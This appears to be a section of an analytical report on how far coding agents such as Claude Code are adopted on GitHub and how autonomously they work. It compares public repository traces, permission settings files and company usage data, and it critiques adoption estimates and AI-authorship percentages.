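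Claude Code now adds a link to the user's session by default when it commits from the cloud or under remote control, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Claude Code schreibt Session-Links in Commits*. The link appears on its own line in the commit message, and users have known about it since June 2026. It could improve the counts, because outsiders could group commits that share a link and count a session with 20 commits once. The result would be closer to a count of tasks than any total of commits, but it would cover only these sessions and only the users who leave the link on.

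## The share of GitHub projects that use coding agents

A few heavy users can dominate a count of commits or pull requests. Counting projects avoids this, because a project with 10,000 agent commits counts the same as a project with one. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents and treated a project as an adopter if they found at least one in its files, commits or pull requests. More than half of the adopters had a trace in their files, although Khosravani and Mockus describe the method as based on pull requests.

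### How the count works

The researchers began with a list of GitHub projects that had at least ten stars. On 29 August 2025 they selected every project on it that was not a fork, had at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and had been active in the previous three months. This left 130,621 of the hundreds of millions of projects on GitHub. They later lost about 2,000 of these, mostly because the projects had become unavailable, and dropped some 500 that held only personal settings.

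They searched the rest with 196 rules covering 63 agents. Almost half of the rules detect files such as CLAUDE.md, where developers write instructions for Claude Code. The others detect agents' names in commits, branch names and pull request labels. The researchers also checked each project's .gitignore file, which lists files that developers want to keep out of the repository. A developer who lists CLAUDE.md there probably has that file on her computer. In February 2026, a .gitignore entry was the only trace of an agent in the files of 2,606 projects.

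Two researchers checked about 400 each of files, commits and pull requests by hand. They found no clear errors among the files, eight among the commits and one among the pull requests. But they drew all of these from projects with both file and commit traces, where a match is especially likely to be real. The error rate could be higher in projects with only commit traces, which made up nearly half of the adopters.

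One false match is enough to misclassify a project as an adopter, so later runs will need to account for the commits that Visual Studio Code wrongly credited to Copilot in 2026.

### From 15% to 33% of older projects

Robbes and colleagues first estimated adoption at 15% to 19% in October 2025. They have since repeated the search twice and added a sample of new projects, described in Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*.

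| Date of search | Projects | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | Older | 15% | 19% |
| 21 February 2026 | Older (128,018) | 22% | 29% |
| Early April 2026 | Older (127,670) | 26% | 33% |
| Early April 2026 | Created after 29 August 2025 (12,794) | 72% | 76% |

The lower estimate covers projects with a visible trace, and the higher one adds a guess at how many use agents without leaving any.

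The February and April searches of older projects used the same list, so new projects can't explain the rise between them. Adoption also sped up. The lower estimate rose by about 0.4 percentage points a week from October to February and by about 0.7 points a week from February to April. Robbes and colleagues connect the faster growth in early 2026 with more capable models released at the end of 2025.

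Better detection may explain some of the growth before February. The researchers knew of about three dozen agents in October and had rules for detecting 63 by February. The effect was probably small, because five tools accounted for more than 80% of adoption.

But the share can hardly fall, because the search covers all commits since January 2025. A project that merged one agent commit in March 2025 and never used an agent again still counts in April 2026. The estimates therefore show how many projects have tried an agent. A count limited to the latest month would be better for detecting a decline.

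An independent study, *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026), found agent files in 4,738 of 36,710 older projects, or 12.9%. The comparable figure from the April search was 12.3%. The study started from a March 2026 list and kept projects that were at least 18 months old and had two or more contributors. The match is partly luck, because the study looked for only five tools and chose busier projects.

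### The estimate for new projects, step by step

The 72% for new projects comes from adding three groups that don't overlap.

| Trace | New projects | Share of 12,794 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent files in the repository | 6,169 | 48.2% |
| Agent files mentioned only in .gitignore | 1,511 | 11.8% |
| No file trace, but at least one agent-assisted commit | 1,510 | 11.8% |
| Total | 9,190 | 71.8% |

The first two groups together make up 7,680 projects with file traces. Of these, 5,624 also had agent-assisted commits, which is 73.23%. For the higher estimate, Robbes and colleagues assume that agent users without file traces are just as likely to leave commit traces. The 1,510 projects with only commit traces would then be 73.23% of all the users in that group:

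1,510 ÷ 0.7323 ≈ 2,062

Adding these to the 7,680 gives 9,742 projects, or 76% of the sample.

Ecologists use the same arithmetic to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks. Here, file traces are the first catch and commit traces the second. In all, 7,134 projects had commit traces (5,624 + 1,510), so the estimate is

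7,680 × 7,134 ÷ 5,624 ≈ 9,742.

The method assumes that a developer who leaves one kind of trace is neither more nor less likely to leave the other, which probably isn't true. Someone who keeps agent files out of her repository may also switch off the co-author line, which makes the estimate of users too low. Devin pushes the estimate too high, because it works mainly in the cloud and can leave marks on pull requests without adding any files.

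The estimate depends heavily on this assumption. If users without file traces leave commit traces only half as often as those with them, it rises from 76% to 92%.

The method also assumes that every project with a file trace uses an agent, but 2,056 of the 7,680 had no agent-assisted commits. Some of their developers may have written an instruction file, tried an agent once and given up. If half of those 2,056 projects don't use agents, the same method gives 66%, which is below the supposed lower limit.

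The range of 72% to 76% is therefore not a margin of error. The 72% is a good count of projects with traces, but the number that use agents could be higher or lower. In their earlier paper, Robbes and colleagues call their higher estimate "a very rough approximation".

Robbes and colleagues suspect that much of the agent work in new projects leaves no marks. The median commit without an agent mark adds 10 lines in older projects and 29 in new ones, and they find it implausible that people have become so much more productive. The difference could also arise because young projects need more new code, whereas work on mature ones often consists of small repairs. Comparing the new projects with the first months of projects from 2022, before coding agents were available, would help to separate the two explanations.

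### From one instruction file to most of the commits

A project counted as an adopter may have only a single forgotten instruction file, or agents may write nearly all of its code. For projects with agent files in the repository, Robbes and colleagues calculated the share of commits since the first trace of an agent that were agent-assisted. They left out ordinary bots.

| Agent-assisted share of commits | New adopters | Older adopters |
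|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 31.5% |
| Under 1% | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| 1% to 5% | 13.4% | 17.9% |
| 5% to 20% | 15.6% | 22.6% |
| Over 20% | 41.2% | 21.1% |

The percentages in the table are shares of adopters with visible files. A rough estimate for all projects adds the other adopters and assumes that those with few commits are like the rest. By this estimate, agents assisted with more than a fifth of commits in about 27% of new projects, compared with about 5% of older ones. New projects were therefore more than five times as likely as older ones to use agents this heavily, but less than three times as likely to have any trace of them.

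New projects that adopt agents are also more likely to use them very heavily. Agents rarely assist with a very high share of commits in older projects that have adopted them, but the number of new projects rises again at the top of the scale, where agents assist with more than 80% of commits.

The 23% with no agent-assisted commits may have used agents without marking their work, or may not have used them at all. Among older adopters, 21% never changed their agent instruction files after adding them, compared with 8% of new adopters. A file that nobody updates is weaker evidence of regular use, though good instructions may not need changing.

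The percentages can also be too high. When an agent-marked pull request contains several commits by its author, the researchers count them all as agent-assisted, even if a person wrote some of them. They have to do this for Codex, which doesn't sign its commits.

### Why new projects are not a sample of all software

Many of the new projects are AI tools. Their most common topic labels include "mcp", "ai-agents", "agent-skills" and "claude-code". People who build tools for coding agents are more likely than most to use them.

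The programming languages also suggest that the new projects are a different kind of software. Java appears in 3.1% of older adopters and 0.7% of new ones, while Rust appears in 5.3% of older adopters and 10.5% of new ones. A bank's payment system is more likely to resemble the older projects.

The sampling rules may favour agent users too. A new project had at most about seven months to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, which is easier with an agent. For example, 1,000 projects might start in the autumn, half of them with agents. If 30% of the agent projects but only 10% of the others reached the thresholds by April, the sample would contain 150 agent projects and 50 others. Measured adoption would be 75%, when the true figure was 50%. Robbes and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias but do not estimate its size.

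Even within the new sample, adoption was higher among younger projects. About 72% of the youngest projects, only weeks old, had file traces, compared with 44% of those about six months old. Rapid adoption would produce this pattern, but so would the sampling rules, because the youngest projects must have grown very fast to qualify.

The figure for new projects has little effect on the overall share, because the older list is ten times as long. Across both lists, 42,973 of 140,464 projects (31%) had a trace of a coding agent.

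Projects with more contributors are also more likely to count as adopters, because a trace from one contributor is enough. If each contributor had a 5% chance of leaving a trace, independently of the others, a project with two contributors would have a 10% chance of counting and one with 50 would have a 92% chance. Real contributors influence each other, but this effect may help explain why busy projects show more adoption. Among older projects, 31% of those with the most pull requests had file traces, compared with 8% of those with the fewest.

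The projects are also not independent. The home-automation group ioBroker had 48 projects in the older sample, and all of them had adopted agents by February. One developer accounted for 110 of the new adopters, more than Microsoft.

Public projects may also understate how much agents are used at work. Because agents cost money, Robbes and colleagues expect more use in companies that pay for them than among volunteers.

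### Changing marks

The researchers warn that traces are incomplete, differ between tools and change quickly. For example, AGENTS.md began as the instruction file for Codex, but many agents now read it. The file is still good evidence that a project has prepared for an agent, but it no longer shows which one. Robbes and colleagues estimate that about 6,000 projects in the February search used Codex. This estimate depends on the assumption that Codex accounts for about 90% of the projects with a generic instruction file and no sign of Codex itself.

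A change in how agents sign commits affects a count of projects less than a count of commits. If Claude Code stopped signing commits, its commit count would fall sharply, but most projects with a CLAUDE.md file would still count as adopters. The drawback is that those projects would also still count if their developers stopped using the agent.

### Permission settings in public repositories

These counts don't measure how autonomously agents work. Some developers commit permission settings, which are more direct evidence because they list what an agent may do without asking. Two teams have counted these settings in thousands of repositories or files, but neither used a random sample.

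*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by researchers at the software company Red Hat, examined 2,660 public repositories set up for coding agents. In 67 of them (2.5%), the settings allowed an agent to run any shell command or gave it broad access to a program, such as Python, that can run other code. Most of the repositories had no settings that could show this. Among the 533 with settings or hooks (scripts that run at set points in an agent's work), the share was 12.6%.

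The team found the repositories through topic labels, recommended lists and marketplaces for agent add-ons, and excluded those with only instruction files. The sample therefore over-represents enthusiasts with elaborate setups.

UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 of Claude Code's local settings files from public repositories in a study published in January.

| Allowed without asking | Share of files |
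|---|---|
| Delete files (rm) | 22.2% |
| Upload commits (git push) | 19.7% |
| Run any Python program | 14.5% |
| Open a new shell and run any command | 2.6% |

Only 1.1% of the files had any rule forbidding an action.

These files show how people relax their supervision. When Claude Code asks to run a command, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". Anthropic explains that the tool then saves this rule in the local settings file. If the leap-day developer chooses this option for her test command, the agent can run the tests without asking her again. UpGuard's data give outsiders a rare view of which commands developers let agents run without asking each time.

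But developers usually keep local settings files out of their repositories. Those who publish them may be less careful than other users, and so may grant broader permissions.

UpGuard's most alarming figure, that 29% of files allowed the search command "find", also needs correcting. UpGuard warned that this command can run any other program. Kapner and colleagues at first assumed the same, but removed 62 findings after learning from Claude Code's documentation that the tool does not automatically approve the forms of "find" that run programs or delete files. They consulted the documentation in September, so it may not describe the version used by the developers whose files UpGuard studied.

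Most adopters publish no settings. Galster and colleagues found settings files in only 16.4% of the repositories with traces of Claude Code. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers choose the equivalent Copilot settings on GitHub's website, so a search of repository files can't find them.

A project's files also don't show whether people use Claude Code's most autonomous modes. In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Another mode, bypassPermissions, skips ordinary approval requests. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), neither mode takes effect when someone sets it in a project's settings. If those settings specify bypassPermissions, the session starts in manual mode instead, where the user approves edits and most commands, so a researcher who counted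 the setting as a sign of unsupervised work would mislabel supervised sessions.

A missing settings file doesn't mean that a person approves each step, either. Anthropic now makes auto mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in Visual Studio Code. Users in this mode see fewer approval requests, so they have fewer chances to click "don't ask again". A long list of permissions may therefore come from someone who still works in manual mode, and the lists could get shorter as agents become more autonomous.

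Neither count follows the same projects over time, which would be a better test of a drift towards autonomy. Researchers could start with the dataset from Galster and colleagues, which includes 472 settings files or folders and the dates when developers created them. They could then check each file's history to see whether its permissions became broader, treating changes to Claude Code's default mode as breaks in the series.

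## What company usage data show that the outside signals miss

A public settings file shows at most what a developer lets an agent do. Anthropic can see what happens in the sessions themselves, and it published some of its findings in February 2026 in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. The paper uses two sets of records. The first is interactive Claude Code sessions, which the company can follow from start to finish. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' programs on its public API, which it can examine only one at a time. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, so Claude did most of the classifying.

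### How long Claude Code works alone

The researchers timed each turn from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. At four turns a session, a turn that long occurs about once in 250 sessions.

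Claude Code's longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January. Its user base doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suspects that turns shortened because new users worked differently and other users had gone back from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. An outsider counting users or commits in those weeks would have seen only growth.

Turn length is itself only a proxy for autonomy, because it also depends on the model's speed and the task's difficulty. Anthropic sells a version of Opus 4.6 that writes 2.5 times as fast, which could cut a 45-minute turn to as little as 18 minutes even if the user supervises it just as closely. Harder tasks tend to make turns longer.

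Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It says the longest turns did not jump in length when new models came out but grew smoothly, so users' growing trust may have mattered as much as the models' abilities. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person nearly five hours.

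The METR comparison adds little, as Anthropic partly concedes, because its five-hour figure is the time a person would need. A model might do the same job in 40 minutes. The staff figures are better evidence, but they come from people who know the tool unusually well.

### Approvals and interruptions

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic interprets the increase as users gradually coming to trust the tool.

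Part of the difference may arise because heavy users were readier to hand over control from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would show how much of the difference comes from experience.

The overall rate can also fall while every user becomes more trusting. If the rate is 20% for new users and 40% for experienced users, and each group accounts for half of all sessions, the overall rate is 30%. If new sign-ups then raise new users' share of sessions to three-quarters, the overall rate drops to 25%, although nobody has become more cautious.

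Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to users watching the task as a whole instead of approving each step. That is plausible, but they may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. Some interruptions also happen for reasons other than oversight. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

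Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Someone looking at an approval setting in a public repository wouldn't see this kind of check.

On the public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share involving a person was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. These shares are probably too high, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes labeled a person as involved when nobody was, while its labels of nobody involved were nearly always right. But a customer may also review an agent's work later, in a system that Anthropic can't see.

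The approval figures are already out of date because auto mode is now the default in the terminal. A repeat of the study would probably find far fewer manual approvals, and much of the drop would come from the new default.

### Who decides, and how much happens per prompt

Anthropic's June 2026 follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, used different measures. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it).

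Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than 100. It averaged 12 in sessions where the user showed expert knowledge of the task and five in sessions with novices. It took about 16 when it controlled the planning and about eight when the user kept control of execution.

OpenRouter could estimate actions per prompt by counting the tool calls between one final answer and the next, but this count is a weak guide to whether the user or Claude was in charge. The average is only twice as high in sessions where Claude makes most of the plans as in sessions where the user makes most of the detailed decisions, while a single prompt can lead to anywhere from a few actions to over 100.

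| Quantity | Anthropic's figure | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a turn | Median of about 45 seconds | A rough estimate, if a routing platform published request times |
| Sessions without manual approval | About 20% for new users, over 40% for very experienced ones | Only hints from public settings files |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% to 9% | Nothing |
| Actions per prompt | About 10 | An estimate from chains of tool calls |
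| Planning decisions made by users | About 70% | Nothing without the text |
| Software's share of API tool calls | Nearly 50% | Programming's share of tokens on OpenRouter |

Data from two platforms, measured in different ways, point to software as the main use of agents. OpenRouter reported that programming made up more than half of its tokens in late November 2025, and Anthropic found that software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls on its API at about the same time.

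Both methods also give long tasks more weight, as Anthropic acknowledges for its own sample, so their agreement is good evidence about the volume of agent work but weak evidence about the number of tasks.

### Work that leaves no commit

Only 56% of the sessions in the June study were mainly about writing, fixing or testing code. Another 17% were about operating software (such as deploying or monitoring it), 14% about planning a change or understanding an existing system, and 13% about analysing data or writing documents. Few of these other sessions would normally end in a pull request.

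The same categories grew fastest. Between October and April, operating software rose from 14% to 21% of sessions, and analysis and writing rose from about 10% to 20%. A count of commits would have missed most of that growth even if every repository had been public.

Fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions over the same months and averaged 26%. Khosravani and Mockus found bug-fix words in 55.4% of Claude Code's public commits. Much of the gap arises because the 26% is a share of all sessions, including those that weren't mainly about code. Fixing accounts for 46% of the sessions that were (26 ÷ 56). The rest of the gap could easily come from sessions that build a feature and correct it along the way, which Anthropic would count once, as building.

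Company data also miss some usage. The June study leaves out non-interactive use, in which a program or a schedule starts Claude Code with no user in the conversation. Anthropic describes this as a substantial share of activity but has no framework yet for measuring it. The most autonomous work is probably in this category. Public code captures some non-interactive use, because an agent that runs on a schedule can still sign its commits.

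### Ninety per cent at Anthropic, 88% at Google

Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the company's IPO prospectus. The Decoder reported in mid-2026 that the share was more than 80%, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025.

Decrypt reported in October 2026, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. At first sight, Google DeepMind has automated about an eighth of its coding, compared with nine-tenths at the other company.

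But Anthropic counts who wrote the code, and Google counts whether a person was involved in the change. When the leap-day developer tells her agent to find the bug and reads the result, the agent has written all the code and she has been involved in the change. A company where every engineer worked like this could truthfully report 100% on both measures.

Google also reported in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new production code and that engineers approved it, according to *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security* (Blake, 2026). If both of Google's percentages applied to the same 100 changes, AI would have written 75 and people would have steered or contributed to 88, so at least 63 would have involved both. The two percentages date from different months and may use different units, but they don't contradict each other.

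Anthropic has also released a figure closer to Google's measure. iProfesional's *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude takes part in more than 90% of the company's research and development but reaches a level called AL4 in only 26% of tasks. ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026), a wire story, reports that the share was 0% in February and describes Claude as doing this work by itself. But in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says that Claude led the work under human supervision, as judged by its own models.

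That 26% isn't directly comparable with the 12% of Google's changes that needed no human, because Google might well count a task that Claude leads under supervision as one that a person steered. Still, the rise from almost nothing to 26% in six months is the clearest published sign of a shift towards autonomy inside an AI company, and none of the outside signals could have shown it.

### Why public code shows almost none of this

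Companies keep most of their production code private. Even GitHub's total leaves out code that companies keep on their own servers, as Google does with most of its code. An engineer at such a company could merge 50 agent-written changes in a day without any of them appearing in a public count.

Even a perfect public count of pull requests would miss much of the work behind them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes how the team behind Claude Code reviews its code now that Claude writes roughly 90% of it. One pull request, which AIDev would have counted once, went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Over ten hours, that would average less than 12 minutes per round, which is hard to imagine without automated reviewers.

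Adoption rates at an AI company would differ from those elsewhere even if outsiders could see all of the code, because the company's engineers have free access to its best models and strong encouragement to use them.

The direction and timing can still be compared. The AI-generated share of Google's code rose from 50% in autumn 2025 to 75% in April 2026. Over almost the same period, the share of older public projects with a visible agent trace rose from 15% to 26% in the counts by Robbes and colleagues. Agents' share of all pull requests on GitHub then rose from 17% in March to more than 40% in September. All three series rise steeply, and the AI companies are well ahead of everyone else.

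Google's 50% may overstate its lead. "AI-generated" code can include lines that a tool completed while an engineer typed, and the published percentage doesn't separate these from code written by agents.

### What the filing adds about business use

Anthropic's prospectus also reports that about 11,900 business customers spend more than $100,000, and that Claude Enterprise users who don't code average under $75 a month (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Most of these customers probably send their requests directly to Anthropic, so OpenRouter's data doesn't include them, and the users who don't code leave nothing in public repositories.

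Spending doesn't show whether those users ran agents. At the price in OpenRouter's example, about 51 cents per million typical agentic tokens, $75 would buy almost 150 million tokens, enough for a great deal of agent work. The same $75 could also pay for a subscription that someone uses twice a week to edit emails.

The figures also describe one moment, so they can't be compared with the rise in agentic tokens' share of OpenRouter traffic from 8% to 76% in a year. A monthly count of business customers whose programs make long chains of tool calls would allow that comparison. Anthropic could produce this count for its API if it found a reliable way to group separate requests into sessions.

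### Reasons to doubt the companies' own numbers

Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, notes that Anthropic doesn't define the contributions counted in the prospectus's 90% figure. A contribution could be a line, an edit or a set of changes. Anthropic also doesn't disclose how much of Claude's code reaches production without human changes.

Another figure in the same filing shows why the unit matters. The average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of that, the other 10% would still be 4.5 times as much as the average engineer produced in 2024, when people wrote nearly all of it. People don't type 4.5 times as fast as they did two years ago. There are two likely explanations. Claude's share may be about 98%, which fits "more than 90%" and would mean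 that people's own output stayed level. Or the two figures may count different things. A share of changes, for instance, gives a person's one-line correction the same weight as 2,000 lines from Claude.

The multiple was much lower in the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to The Decoder. Going from eight to 45 in one quarter would be more than a fivefold rise, while Amplifying's count of Claude Code's public pull requests grew three-and-a-half-fold between June and late October. Internal work may have grown faster than public work. But code that engineers "ship" and code that they "contribute" may also be different measures, and outsiders have no way to find out.

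Companies choose their figures to support a point, and Anthropic and Google could probably each have published the kind of figure the other did. Anthropic presents the 45-fold rise to investors as proof that Claude multiplies the work of its staff. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes AI that helps to build its successors as the company's core business plan, which gives Anthropic a strong reason to show a high share of AI-written code. Google published its 88% alongside the claim that AI had not significantly sped up its progress.

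Companies also choose what to stop publishing. The June study doesn't update turn length, auto-approval or interruptions, so the February series end just as Claude Code's growth took off. That may be reasonable, since the June study examined expertise and jobs, but the best inside measures of autonomy therefore cover only a few months.

Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so the 90% probably matches something in Anthropic's records, but nobody outside the company has checked it. Anthropic warns that third parties have not verified several of its operating metrics, and the cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged whether the prospectus is accurate. The 90% would also be very hard to prove false because its unit is undefined.

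### Where the two kinds of data meet

Company usage data and outside signals both show that agent use grew quickly from late 2025 and that software was its main field. To show how fast agentic coding has spread, Anthropic's June study cites public code data, reporting that the share of GitHub projects with agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. A company's own logs can't supply that figure because they don't include its competitors' users.

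Company usage data differ from the outside signals on how much AI is used and how autonomously it works. AI-written code is far more common inside the leading AI companies than in public projects. In early 2026, every outside count was rising, but the median length of a Claude Code turn was flat and the longest turns were getting shorter. The growth in tokens and commits that winter therefore did not mean that agents were working more autonomously, at least in interactive use of Claude Code.

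Some researchers have begun to combine company usage data with outside signals. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines usage records exported from Claude Code with measures of output from GitHub, and examines the longest turns and how much people were involved in them. The dataset is proprietary, and companies that pay for such measurement are unlikely to be typical. Anthropic has also run a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of aggregate Claude usage, though Anthropic kept control of the data and the analysis tool.

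Nobody can yet compare how autonomously people use different companies' agents. Anthropic measures how long turns last and counts approvals, while Google counts changes that needed a person, and these measures can't be converted into one another. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could start by reporting the same measure every quarter, such as the share of merged code changes that no person had read. That measure would cover private code and be comparable whether the agent had worked for 45 seconds or all night.
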